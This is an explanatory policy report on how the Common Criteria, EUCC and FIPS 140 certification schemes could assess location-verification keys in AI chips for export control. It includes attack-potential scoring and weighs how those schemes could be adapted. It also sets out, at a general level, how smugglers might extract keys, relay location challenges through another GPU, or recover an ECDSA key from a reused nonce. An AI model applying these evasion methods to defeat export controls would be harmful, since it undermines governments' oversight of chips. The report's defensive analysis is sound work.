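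An assessor may not be able to see everything about how a foreign laboratory tested a chip. Under the 2000 text, a laboratory, certification body or member may disclose commercial secrets only with the owner's written agreement. This rule would benefit Nvidia by limiting how many people can study its key storage. But a government worried about a weak certifier might need Nvidia's permission to see the most important evidence.

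atsec (2013), writing from inside the evaluation industry, argued that these checks were too weak. It complained that the arrangement did not specify what technical competence certifiers and laboratories needed, or how members should supervise them to get comparable results. atsec evaluates products for a living and has an interest in how the rules turn out, but the complaint fits what the members themselves did next.

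### Why the ceiling fell to EAL 2

The 2000 arrangement covered EAL 1 to EAL 4. In September 2012 the management committee met in Paris and agreed that members would write more profiles together and recognise other evaluations only up to EAL 2. CCRA (2012) reported that every nation supported collaborative profiles but that two unnamed nations objected to the EAL 2 limit.

EAL 4 had come to mean different things for different products. According to slides presented at the smart-card conference CARDIS in 2012, the level might not mean the same for a smart card as for a larger product. The slides described the new policy as a "retreat to EAL2" for most product types. A smart card is small, and specialists had spent years collecting the attacks that laboratories should try on it. A large operating system has far more places to look for weaknesses, so two laboratories could follow the general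 method and test quite different things.

Governments may also have distrusted each other. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a commentary from atsec, says that some nations had apparently concluded they could no longer trust others' certificates at the old levels. This is an outsider's reading, and the committee did not give it as an official reason. If it is right, the members responded mainly by reducing what they had to accept from each other.

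Collaborative profiles were supposed to make evaluations comparable. Each comes with a supporting document that describes the tests for each requirement, so laboratories in Tokyo and Bonn should do roughly the same work. According to the slides, the idea came from the smart-card industry, where technical communities had long maintained shared methods. Members also expected several governments to use the same profiles when buying products, so vendors would not have to satisfy a different list in each country. CCRA's *Vision Statement* added the aim of raising the general security of certified products "without severely impacting price and timely availability".

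Smugglers could read a fixed set of tests for location verification, look for an attack it omits, and expect every laboratory to miss that attack. The profile would therefore need to let laboratories devise their own attacks, which would bring back some of the differences that collaborative profiles were meant to remove.

The change took several years. A year after the Paris meeting, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the CCRA's website, none of them collaborative. According to BSI, a transition period for evaluations already under way and for updates to old certificates lasted until 8 September 2017.

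### How members write a collaborative profile

An international technical community of vendors, laboratories, member governments and academics writes the profile. A few governments may first set out the essential security requirements, as the Swedish and German certification schemes did for databases. The community then defines the threats and assumptions, drafts the profile and supporting document, and publishes them for comment.

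Governments can publish endorsement statements for the finished profile. Common Criteria Portal's *Network Fundamentals and Firewalls* lists these statements with the profile for network devices such as routers and switches. According to Common Criteria Portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, when a certification scheme first uses the profile, it should check whether the supporting document follows the Common Criteria and its methodology, and report any problem to the CCRA's development board. If it reports none, the document counts as approved for all members.

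The profile for dedicated security components is probably the closest existing model for AI chips. These components protect and use keys inside a larger device, much as the root of trust does in a GPU. The technical community published a document on capabilities, assumptions and threats in December 2016, then public drafts of the profile in May 2019 and March 2020. It published version 1.0 on 17 September 2020, almost three years and nine months after the first document.

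Other profiles took less time, though the available dates start at different stages. The dates for network devices come from ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP* (2015), and the rest come from the portal's notices.

| Profile | First public document in the record | Version 1.0 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security components | Capabilities, assumptions and threats, December 2016 | September 2020 | Almost 3 years 9 months |
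| Databases | Essential security requirements, October 2016 | June 2020 | About 3 years 8 months |
| Printers and similar devices | First draft profile, September 2021 | October 2022 | About 13 months |
| Network devices | First draft supporting document, September 2014 | February 2015 | Less than 6 months |

The printer and network-device figures exclude work done before the first draft. The profile for dedicated security components took about 16 months from its own first draft, much closer to the printer profile's time. The slow part was getting from a description of the threats to a draft.

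A group that started on an AI chip profile in January 2027 and worked at the pace of the dedicated security components group would finish around October 2030. If it started with a good draft and matched the printer group's pace, it could finish in early 2028. Governments could help by agreeing beforehand on the threats, especially on how much time, money and access to assume a smuggler has. The profile would describe a type of product, so it could cover several generations of chips, although evaluating each chip would take additional time.

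The profile would need updates after its first version. ND iTC, the network-device community, published version 4.0 of its profile in November 2025, about ten years after the first. The group for dedicated security components released drafts of version 2.0 in June and September 2024, and the portal's notices through the end of 2025 include no finished version. Attacks on location checks would also improve, and an old profile might leave laboratories testing for outdated ones.

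Vendor participation is useful because vendors know how their products work, but it also lets them influence the requirements. If a router maker tried to weaken a test, its many competitors might object. Only a few companies design leading AI chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest. A profile written largely by Nvidia might suit its own chips but set the minimum effort an attacker must need to extract a key too low. Governments would need enough of their own experts in the group to notice.

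### Current members

In August 2026 the Common Criteria Portal listed 18 members that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them. The portal's *Members of the CCRA* is the source for the operators of the national schemes below.

| State | Standing in August 2026 | Operator of the national scheme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues and accepts | National Information Assurance Partnership, in the Department of Defense |
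| Japan | Issues and accepts | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| South Korea | Issues and accepts | IT Security Certification Center |
| Netherlands | Issues and accepts | TrustCB, a company |
| Germany | Issues and accepts | BSI |
| United Kingdom | Accepts only | No longer issues certificates |
| Taiwan | Not a member | None under the CCRA |

The five issuing states in the table contribute to the AI chip supply chain and could begin work on a chip profile without admitting new members. Of the three countries that Avellar and Grunewald consider at high risk of chip diversion, Singapore and Malaysia also issue certificates, but Thailand is not a member. China is not a member either.

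The membership of Singapore and Malaysia has advantages and risks for an exporting state such as the United States. Both governments already have certification bodies that could examine a location check for hidden functions, so they would not have to rely on American assurances that there are none. But the United States would also be expected to recognise their certificates, including any for chips it fears will be smuggled through their territory. American officials might hesitate to accept such a certificate for an export-controlled processor, even if they would accept one for an office firewall.

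Germany and the Netherlands also belong to an EU-wide Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which is replacing national schemes. According to a 2023 draft of the EU regulation, quoted by the industry association Eurosmart (2023), member states should end their participation in the CCRA in areas the regulation covers. The CCRA still listed both countries as issuing members in August 2026. If EU countries withdrew, the United States and Japan would need another agreement to recognise German or Dutch chip certificates.

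The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British vendors and buyers showed little demand for it. The UK still accepts certificates and promised to keep helping with collaborative profiles. It could therefore help write the requirements for AI chips, but a vendor would have to get the certificate from another country.

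Taiwan's absence is more awkward, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. A Taiwanese company can still have a product certified in Japan or the Netherlands, and a foreign laboratory could visit a Taiwanese factory if the company agreed. Taiwan's government could also accept foreign certificates on its own. But it cannot issue certificates that CCRA members plan to recognise, and it has no vote on the management committee. To join, Taiwan would need the consent of all 36 members, which may be hard to get because it lacks formal diplomatic relations with most countries. An arrangement that relied on Taiwanese inspectors to check how factories install keys would probably have to provide for them separately.

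## Recognition at high assurance among a few European states

Under the CCRA, governments can generally expect other members to recognise only tests against attackers of basic ability. A chip smuggler could be far more capable, and could hire experts, rent a laboratory and ruin dozens of chips while learning to extract the keys from the rest. A few European states recognise one another's tests against attackers this capable, but only for certain products and only from certifiers that have shown they can judge such tests.

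### SOG-IS and its technical domains

These states first cooperated through SOG-IS, the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security. Its *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) lists agencies from eight countries: France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*, 17 EU member states eventually used the framework.

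Members recognised certificates up to EAL 4 for any kind of product. They recognised higher levels only within a technical domain, a group of similar products that laboratories attack and score in an agreed way. The 2010 agreement defined one domain, "smart cards and similar devices". Members later added "hardware devices with security boxes", which covers products, such as payment terminals, that rely on a tamper-resistant casing.

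SOG-IS gave three reasons for treating smart cards separately: attackers can often get hold of them, they may contain secret keys, and they have to protect themselves. All three apply to an AI chip that signs location challenges. But SOG-IS also contrasted smart cards with general-purpose hardware such as a PC, and most of a GPU is more like a PC than a smart card.

A certifier had to qualify separately for each domain. It needed more than a year's standing at EAL 4 and at least three recognised certificates. Experts from other members then shadowed its work, as under the CCRA. They could also inspect its laboratories and have the applicant look for weaknesses in products the members had chosen. When the agreement took effect, only the French, German, British and Dutch certifiers had qualified for smart cards, and the Spanish one had applied.

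Only countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association could join the agreement, which ruled out the United States, Japan and South Korea. The agreement also excluded purely commercial certifiers, because it relied on "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". Governments that distrust each other's handling of AI chips might also want to exclude commercial certifiers, but this would limit the number of certifiers.

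### The EUCC

The EU has turned this cooperation into law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for EU-wide certification schemes, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created one, the EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. The EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the old national schemes had to stop issuing certificates at the start of March 2026.

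EUCC certification is voluntary for vendors, but the European Commission says that all member states will recognise the certificates. CCRA members only "plan to" recognise certificates.

An EUCC certificate has one of two assurance levels, "substantial" or "high". The level depends on AVA_VAN, the part of a Common Criteria evaluation in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 count as "substantial", and levels 3 to 5 count as "high". Viou (2026) argues that this makes certificates easier for buyers to read, because the assurance level depends directly on how hard the laboratory looked for weaknesses. But "high" covers a wide range, so a government buying AI chips should ask for the AVA_VAN number. Vendors that use a certification label must print this number on it.

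A product can normally reach AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 only if it belongs to one of the two technical domains or to a category with its own approved protection profile. A national authority can approve an exception and an evaluation method, but only where a new domain or profile is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The Commission's example is a product that EU or national law requires to have such a certificate. A law requiring certified location checks might therefore let AI chips qualify for an exception before anyone has agreed on a domain for them.

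Unlike SOG-IS, the EUCC allows commercial certifiers. At the "high" level, both the certifier and the laboratory need authorisation from their national authority as well as ordinary accreditation. atsec runs one such certifier, which can issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4.

Certifiers at the "high" level must also undergo a peer assessment at least every five years, normally on site. The assessors examine the certifier's procedures and technical competence. If the assessment covers a technical domain, they also visit the laboratory and interview its staff about the relevant attacks. They grade any failings, and the certifier commits to a timetable for correcting them. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which is made up of national authorities, then gives an opinion on the assessment report.

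If the certifier misses the deadline, the group may publish a negative opinion. The article on these reports does not automatically revoke the certifier's authorisation, so the immediate penalty is damage to its reputation. That may be enough for a certifier that sells to many vendors, but it may be too weak for AI chips if the certifier has one very large customer that is happy with its work.

### States outside the EU

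A country that wants the EU to recognise its certificates must conclude an agreement with the EU. The European Commission requires the country to have an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties. The country also needs an independent accreditor and working procedures for handling complaints and newly discovered flaws. For "high" certificates, it must have a public certification authority equivalent to those in the EU and accept a form of peer assessment.

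ENISA says full mutual recognition does not yet exist. CCRA members outside the EU recognise EUCC certificates under a temporary arrangement. They continue to treat certificates from public certifiers that take part in the CCRA the same way as before. A certificate from a private certifier qualifies only if a national authority has overseen it. In return, EU countries that belong to the CCRA continue to recognise CCRA certificates.

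This arrangement keeps the CCRA's limits. Of the states most important to the supply of AI chips, only Germany and the Netherlands must recognise each other's certificates at AVA_VAN.5. Nvidia could take a chip to a Dutch certifier without a new agreement, since a vendor doesn't have to be European. But the United States, Japan and South Korea would each have to decide for themselves whether to rely on the deeper tests.

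### How laboratories score an attack

To decide whether a product resists a capable attacker, evaluators score the attacks they find. The score, called attack potential, rises with the effort an attack requires. The product's rating depends on the easiest successful attack, so the vendor wants that attack to score highly.

The rules for smart cards are in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They use six factors:

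- **Time** ranges from under an hour to more than four months.
- **Expertise** ranges from a layman to several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the product** ranges from public documents to secrets known to a few of the vendor's staff.
- **Access** means the number of samples the attacker needs, including any that the attack destroys.
- **Equipment** depends mainly on its price. "Standard" equipment costs up to €10,000, "specialised" equipment up to €200,000, and "bespoke" equipment more than that.
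- **Special samples** are copies with some defences switched off or with a key that the evaluator already knows. A vendor may lend them to the laboratory to save time, and they earn more points if a real attacker would struggle to get one.

The laboratory scores the attack in two phases and adds the scores together. The first phase, identification, covers finding the attack, showing that it works and writing instructions for it. The second, exploitation, covers repeating the attack on another copy of the product. The rules assume that a different person does this, using the instructions.

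GlobalPlatform (2026) notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases and uses different point values. A score of 25 on one scale is therefore not equivalent to 25 on the other, and states would have to agree on a scale before comparing scores for AI chips.

On the smart-card scale, the total determines which attackers the product can resist:

| Score of the easiest attack | Product resists attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN level it can meet | EUCC level |
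|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 2 | Substantial |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | 3 | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential | 4 | High |
| 31 or more | High attack potential | 5 | High |

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory copies the location key out of an AI chip. The details are invented, but the points come from ENISA's rules.

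| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Documents under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Access | 30 to 99 chips | 2 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
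| **Total** | | **17** | | **10** |

The attack scores 27 points, so the chip resists attackers with moderate attack potential. It could meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

If the vendor changes the design so that each repeat takes more than a month, the points for repeating the attack rise from 10 to 14. That brings the total to 31, and the chip could qualify for AVA_VAN.5. If every chip shared the same key, however, nobody would need to repeat the attack after the first extraction, so ENISA's rules would give no points for repeating it. The score would fall to 17, and the chip could get only a "substantial" certificate.

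The total is less informative about smuggling. Suppose a smuggler wants to move 1,000 chips and sets up 20 workstations. If each chip takes at most a week, the work takes at most 50 weeks. If each workstation costs the maximum of €200,000 for specialised equipment, the equipment comes to €4 million, or €4,000 per chip. That may be affordable if the chips sell for tens of thousands of euros each. The redesign adds only four points to the score, but if it raises the time per extraction to more than a month, the same workshop needs over four years. The chips will be worth much less by then, which could make the smuggling unprofitable.

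Governments should therefore ask for the two scores separately. They should also ask whether the chip still works after an attack, because the total may not show this. The access factor counts chips that an attacker ruins in the process, but an attack that extracts the key and leaves the chip useless gets no extra points for that.

The points also depend on judgement. Evaluators often estimate the second phase instead of carrying it out. They seldom spend more than three months attacking a product, and can claim an attack would take over four months only if their measurements support it. The vendor can challenge the result, and if the vendor and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides. Two honest certifiers could differ by a few points, enough to move the chip in this example up or down a level.

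Scores can also fall over time. Equipment gets cheaper, and once certifiers agree that a new attack technique is established, the effort of developing it no longer adds points. An AI chip that barely reached 31 points in 2027 might score less in 2030 with the same design.

ENISA gives an example of how the system around a product can make an attack useless. If a card's issuer deactivates its keys within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week achieves nothing. A dishonest owner will not report an AI chip as lost, but regular location checks could partly serve the same purpose. If extracting the key takes the chip offline for a week, the landmark will detect that it has stopped responding. The owner could avoid this by extracting the key before installing the chip.

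### Could a data-centre GPU qualify?

Current server hardware would probably score poorly on this scale. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies exclude such attacks from their threat models, which define what a product should resist. As with Nvidia's confidential computing, this leaves out the chip's owner, the attacker who matters most to a location check.

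Some designers include physical attacks in their threat models. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, an open-source project on roots of trust, uses the smart-card scoring rules to define an attacker who may be an expert with bespoke equipment. This sets a design goal but does not show that any chip has met it.

OpenPRoT also illustrates a trade-off between publishing a design and earning evaluation points. An importing state that fears hidden functions would want the whole design published. But an attack that needs only public information scores no points for knowledge, while one that needs "critical" secrets scores up to 11 across the two phases. The vendor would have to make up the difference with better physical defences. Publishing still seems better for AI chips, because a design secret can leak and a vendor cannot easily replace chips already sold.

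Keeping the design secret would not prevent a proper evaluation. Under ENISA's rules, sharing secrets with authorised laboratories and certifiers does not reduce the score. For the most sensitive information, evaluators usually work on the vendor's premises. Nvidia could therefore show a laboratory how its chips store keys without sending the design abroad.

#### The whole GPU is probably too large

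ENISA estimates that testing a new smart-card chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months, after the laboratory has analysed where it might be vulnerable. A data-centre GPU has far more circuits, firmware and interfaces. It also depends on memory from other companies and on a host server with its own processor and firmware. The laboratory would need design documents from several suppliers, and a change by any supplier could affect the result.

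A vendor could instead put the whole server in a tamper-resistant casing and use the domain for hardware with security boxes, which has its own scoring document from ENISA, but this is probably impractical for large fleets. Data centres need to cool their servers and replace failed parts, and every authorised opening would give a dishonest owner a chance to tamper with the hardware.

#### A certified core inside an uncertified chip

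A more realistic target is the small part of the GPU that stores the key and signs challenges. The EUCC allows a certificate to cover only part of a product if the certificate states the boundary clearly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) also lists a "Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip" profile among those it recommends for smart cards and similar devices. A system-on-chip combines many functions on one piece of silicon, so this profile is a promising starting point for a security core in a GPU.

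The vendor could then use composite evaluation, in which a laboratory tests a product that depends on another product with its own certificate. Smart-card makers do this when they put an operating system on a certified chip. For a GPU, the process might have four steps:

1. A laboratory evaluates the security core, including its resistance to physical attacks, and a certifier issues a certificate for it.
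2. The laboratory writes a report for later evaluators on what it tested and how software must use the core safely.
3. A second laboratory evaluates the location-check firmware running on the core. It checks that the firmware follows those instructions and attacks the combination.
4. A certifier issues a second certificate, covering the core and the firmware together.

ENISA estimates that the testing in the third step takes one to three person-months for smart cards. The laboratories and certifiers responsible for the two certificates must share the relevant information. If several GPU models used the same core, the vendor could build on the core's certificate for each model, although each new design might expose the core to different attacks.

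The rest of the GPU would remain uncertified, which would leave a serious gap. If the processor could run without its security core, an owner might keep a working core in Singapore to answer challenges while the processor worked in Shenzhen. This would be much harder with the core on the same silicon as the processor than with a separate security chip on the circuit board, which an owner could remove. But the owner might still disable the core in one GPU and use a different GPU to answer its challenges.

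The certificate would therefore have to cover the connection between the core and the processor. A laboratory would need to show that each core responds only on behalf of its own processor, and that the processor will not do useful work if someone disables or replaces the core. For attestation, the laboratory would also have to check how the core gets its measurement of the GPU's firmware. If uncertified circuits can supply a false measurement, the core will sign it, however well it protects its key. The certified area would thus be larger than the core alone, though still much smaller than the whole GPU.

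The evaluation would also cover security measures at factories, because ENISA's rules treat a company that makes chips or their manufacturing masks for the vendor as part of the developer's organisation. For most leading AI chips, this would mean sending evaluators to TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

#### Few laboratories could do the work

To work at EUCC's "high" level, a laboratory must show its national authority that it can judge resistance to attackers with significant skills and resources. For smart cards at AVA_VAN.5, it also needs specialists in physical attacks and access to expensive equipment. Four certifiers were qualified for smart cards in 2010, but Britain's no longer issues certificates. Others have entered since, but not all of them work at the top level; atsec, for example, is limited to AVA_VAN.4.

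It is unclear how many of these laboratories could attack a leading GPU. Their experience is mainly with small chips, and the dense circuits of an advanced processor would probably require newer tools and different methods. If a laboratory failed to extract a key, the reason might be that it lacked equipment that a well-funded smuggler or a hostile state could get.

Allied governments could check this before recognising any certificates. SOG-IS had the right to make applicants look for weaknesses in products of its choosing. Governments could likewise choose a GPU with a weakness they already knew about, give the same GPU to each laboratory, and recognise AVA_VAN.5 results only from laboratories that found the weakness.

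## How FIPS 140 validation works

The United States and Canada issue certificates for cryptographic products jointly, so neither has to recognise the other's. NIST, the US standards body, set up the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) on 17 July 1995 with Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. The programme checks products against FIPS 140, the US standard for modules that perform cryptography, and federal agencies in both countries accept the results. Other governments can accept them too, but they have no part in deciding which products are certified.

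For an AI chip, FIPS 140 validation could cover the key used for location checks and attestation, the circuits that sign with it, and how the chip loads firmware. Validation would not show where the chip is.

### From algorithm tests to a certificate

The vendor first decides which cryptographic module to submit. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* defines a module as all the hardware, software and firmware within a specified boundary that perform cryptographic operations. A module can be a software library, a chip or a card inside a server, and may be only part of the product the vendor sells.

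Next, the vendor runs inputs from NIST's test system through its implementation of each algorithm, and the outputs must match the correct answers. *What is the difference between CAVP and CMVP?*, by the cryptographic software vendor wolfSSL, describes the resulting certificates as a prerequisite for module validation. The tests catch programming mistakes but, as atsec's *Commercial Assurance of Cryptography in North America* points out, give no assurance that the algorithm itself is sound. NIST once approved a random-number generator that many cryptographers suspect of containing a backdoor.

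Random numbers have a separate test. A chip gets them from an entropy source, usually a circuit that samples electrical noise, and NIST refers in its guidance to entropy source validation certificates for these sources. Poor random numbers could expose a location key. ECDSA, a common signature method, normally needs a new secret random number, k, for every signature. The chip computes

s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

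where z is a short summary of the challenge, d is the secret key, and r and s together form the signature. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) If the chip uses the same k for two challenges, r also stays the same, and anyone who sees both signatures can calculate k and then the key:

k = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × k − z₁) ÷ r

A chip's owner runs the network that carries the replies, so the owner can see every signature. The owner could also heat the chip or vary its voltage to try to make the noise circuit repeat its output. Some versions of ECDSA don't need a random k because they derive it from the key and the message, but the chip still needs good random numbers if it generates its own keys.

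The laboratory, which needs accreditation from NIST's NVLAP programme, then tests the whole module. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory works from the Derived Test Requirements, which set out what to check for each requirement in the standard. A vendor that does not want to ship the module can have the laboratory's staff test it on site.

A FIPS 140 laboratory mostly checks the module against a fixed list, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory working at AVA_VAN.5 has to search for attacks and score their difficulty. As with a collaborative protection profile, the fixed list makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but it also lets smugglers see what the tests omit.

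When the laboratory has finished, it sends its documents to the programme with a signed letter recommending validation. The rest of the process has five steps:

1. NIST collects a fee for certain kinds of submission, and does not let them proceed until it has the money.
2. The programme makes a brief first check, called triage, and the laboratory deals with any comments.
3. The submission waits until reviewers are available.
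4. The reviewers read the documents and send the laboratory a single set of comments. The laboratory answers them, which may require more testing.
5. The programme and the laboratory make a final check. The programme then assigns a certificate number and publishes the entry.

Both governments normally review the laboratory's report, but neither tests the module. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues describe the programme as validating "third-party assertions". If the laboratory overlooks a way to read out a key, its report will omit that flaw but may still seem clear and consistent to both governments.

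NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) covers 48 modules and carries one signature for each government. It states that the agencies have not tested reliability and give no warranty. Vendors may label a product as compliant only while it uses the validated version of the module.

A certificate under FIPS 140-3, the current version, normally lasts five years, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, though interim certificates last two. A certificate can also end when the standard changes. NIST's *Certificate #4810*, for a module validated under FIPS 140-2, lists a sunset date of 21 September 2026, the programme's cut-off for FIPS 140-2 certificates.

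Once firmware receives a security patch, it is no longer the validated version. NIST (2016) advises vendors to fix a known risk quickly and then seek expedited validation of the update. This advice is sensible for AI chips too, but an export licence that required validated firmware at all times would forbid owners from following it.

### The module boundary and the four levels

A vendor can validate a whole device or only the part that does the cryptography. Validating a smaller part lets the vendor go longer between revalidations, according to a blog's notes on a talk by the manager of the Canadian side of the programme, *Carolyn French, Manager, Cryptographic Module Validation Program, Communications Security Establishment* (2016). This would help a GPU maker, because most changes to the GPU's firmware would fall outside the validated part.

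Many vendors already draw the boundary inside a chip. Certificate #4810, for example, covers one block of circuits that encrypts and decrypts stored data. A certified security core inside an uncertified GPU, which the Common Criteria would also allow, would therefore be fairly ordinary under FIPS 140. As under the Common Criteria, though, the connection between the core and the processor could fall outside the boundary, and then nobody would test it.

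FIPS 140 has four security levels. The physical requirements below are simplified, and they vary with the type of module.

| Level | Physical protection | What it means if the owner is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Nothing in particular stops the owner from opening the module |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | The owner can open it, but an inspector might notice afterwards |
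| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure that is likely to ruin the module if someone removes it; circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover; protection or testing against extreme temperature and voltage | The owner risks losing the key or the chip |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, followed by erasure of the keys, or, for a single chip, a coating that is very hard to remove without destroying the chip; active protection against extreme temperature and voltage | The owner needs a way around defences designed for a place where nobody guards the module |

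Level 2 does little against a smuggler. A seal deters someone who expects an inspection, but a location check happens over a network, and the landmark server cannot detect a broken seal. Level 2 would help more if governments also called in chips at random for inspection at an embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

Levels 3 and 4 are closer to what a location key needs, but they do not measure how much effort an attack takes. A government cannot tell from a Level 3 certificate whether extracting the key takes a week or a year, or whether the second chip is easier than the first. The standard has a separate area for attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions without opening it. NIST's 2020 supplement set no pass mark for these attacks, so a high level is not necessarily evidence of protection against an owner with a good oscilloscope.

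Laboratories rate each area of the standard separately, and the overall level is the lowest of those ratings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, from the agency that now runs the Canadian side, lists 11 areas and warns that the overall rating may not be the most important one. Apple, for example, has submitted the key-storage hardware in its chips under the label "SL2/PHY3", which apparently means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A government choosing AI chips should ask for the physical rating, because a low rating in another area could pull down the overall level and hide strong physical security.

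### What FIPS 140 could test on an AI chip

The H100, an AI chip from 2022, has several functions that FIPS 140 testing could examine. Nvidia lists an on-chip root of trust, measured boot, authentication and encryption of firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it misbehave. The next table compares the standard with the parts of a location check.

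| Part of the check | What FIPS 140 testing can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | The module restricts access to the key and can erase it | How much time and money an owner needs to extract the key |
| Signing | The module computes signatures correctly, and the vendor has documented the services that use the key | Whether the module signs only location challenges, and how fast it can sign |
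| Firmware loading | The module authenticates new firmware before running it | Whether genuine firmware contains a flaw |
| Reported location | Nothing | Whether the delay and the calibration support the stated distance |
| Landmark network | Only whether a cryptographic module inside a server meets the standard | Whether the servers are where their operator says, and whether they report times honestly |
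| Identity of the chip | The module protects the key it holds | Whether the registry links that key to the right chip, and whether that chip is the one doing the work |

If one GPU answers a location check on behalf of another, the answering module has still kept its key secret and signed correctly, so it meets FIPS 140 even though the check has failed.

FIPS 140 also has no requirements for a module's supply chain or for the vendor's reliability, reputation or ownership, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A laboratory could therefore approve a chip's key storage without visiting the factory where someone might copy the keys. A higher-level Common Criteria evaluation would include the security of the sites involved.

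The programme does not test ownership, which can produce results that an export-control agency would find odd. Its list of pending modules for 30 November 2026 includes one from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that has been subject to US export restrictions since 2019. This is consistent with the programme's rules, because it assesses cryptography and leaves the choice of supplier to buyers. A government that wanted to exclude certain vendors of location-checking chips would need a separate rule.

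### AI chips on the public lists

At least one data-centre GPU, Nvidia's H100, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the GPU received certificate #5446 at Level 2. The H100 was still under review on 24 July 2026, according to an archived list, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate #5445 to 28 July and #5461 to 5 August, so the H100's certificate was probably issued between those dates. The GPU had been in laboratory testing since February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*.

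The module's name suggests that the boundary is the whole GPU, but Corsec does not describe it and refers readers to the public security policy that defines it. A boundary around the whole GPU would include the connection between the root of trust and the processor, which a narrower boundary might exclude. In either case, the Level 2 rating is not evidence that the chip can keep its key from a determined owner.

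The certificate also covers an older generation of GPU, whose firmware Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool cannot attest.

Nvidia has submitted at least one newer part for validation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" under review from 21 August to 6 November 2026. Vera is the CPU that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin GPUs, and the name suggests that the module is inside that CPU. By 30 November, the module was no longer among the 172 that NIST (2026) named as in process. It may have received its certificate or been one of the nine modules that NIST listed without names.

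A second list, NIST's *IUT List* (2026), had 225 modules in laboratory testing on 28 November. None was identifiable as one of the main AI accelerators from Nvidia (GPUs), AMD (Instinct), Google (TPU) or Intel (Gaudi). Vendors choose whether to appear on these lists, so other modules may be in testing but unlisted. AMD has a certificate for the security coprocessor in its "Turin" server processors. The coprocessor could help protect the host machine, but the certificate does not cover an AI accelerator.

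### Why vendors seek validation

Under 15 U.S.C. 278g-3, NIST develops security standards for federal systems, and US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated under FIPS 140. NIST treats information encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

According to the notes on French's talk, Canada has no equivalent legal requirement and instead makes validation a condition of its contracts. Corsec describes FIPS 140 as "very strictly enforced in Canada", but it sells help with validation and so has a reason to emphasise the obligation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends only validated products and advises buyers to check the certificate number. It lists eight typical vendor claims, including "designed for compliance" and "meets all the requirements", and accepts only the one that gives a certificate number.

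These rules work because two governments buy a lot of equipment. They would not by themselves cover an AI chip that a private company in Malaysia buys from a distributor in Singapore. An export-control agency could make validation a licence condition, but the certificate was not designed for that purpose.

### The international standard and other countries

FIPS 140-3 takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its test methods from its companion, ISO/IEC 24759. NIST replaces some of the annexes with its own documents, including the list of approved algorithms. Another state can therefore use nearly the same requirements but reach a different result because it approves different cryptography.

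Japan and South Korea have their own programmes. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also runs the country's Common Criteria scheme, tests modules under the Japan Cryptographic Module Validation Program. The programme follows ISO/IEC 19790 but has its own list of approved algorithms. In South Korea, the National Intelligence Service oversees a programme for modules that protect information in public bodies. Its approved algorithms include Korean designs such as ARIA and LEA. Neither country has to accept a US-Canadian certificate in place of its own.

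European states have no common equivalent of FIPS 140 validation. They mostly examine cryptography as part of Common Criteria evaluations, using an agreed list of algorithms and protocols, while national authorities approve products for classified information. A European buyer can still ask for a FIPS 140 certificate, and many vendors obtain one anyway. On 30 November, Samsung had eight entries on NIST's list of modules in process, and SK hynix had four.

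Using a widely accepted signature method for an AI chip would avoid most disputes about algorithms. It would be harder to persuade the South Korean or Japanese government to rely on a laboratory report reviewed by the United States and Canada instead of examining the chip's key storage itself.

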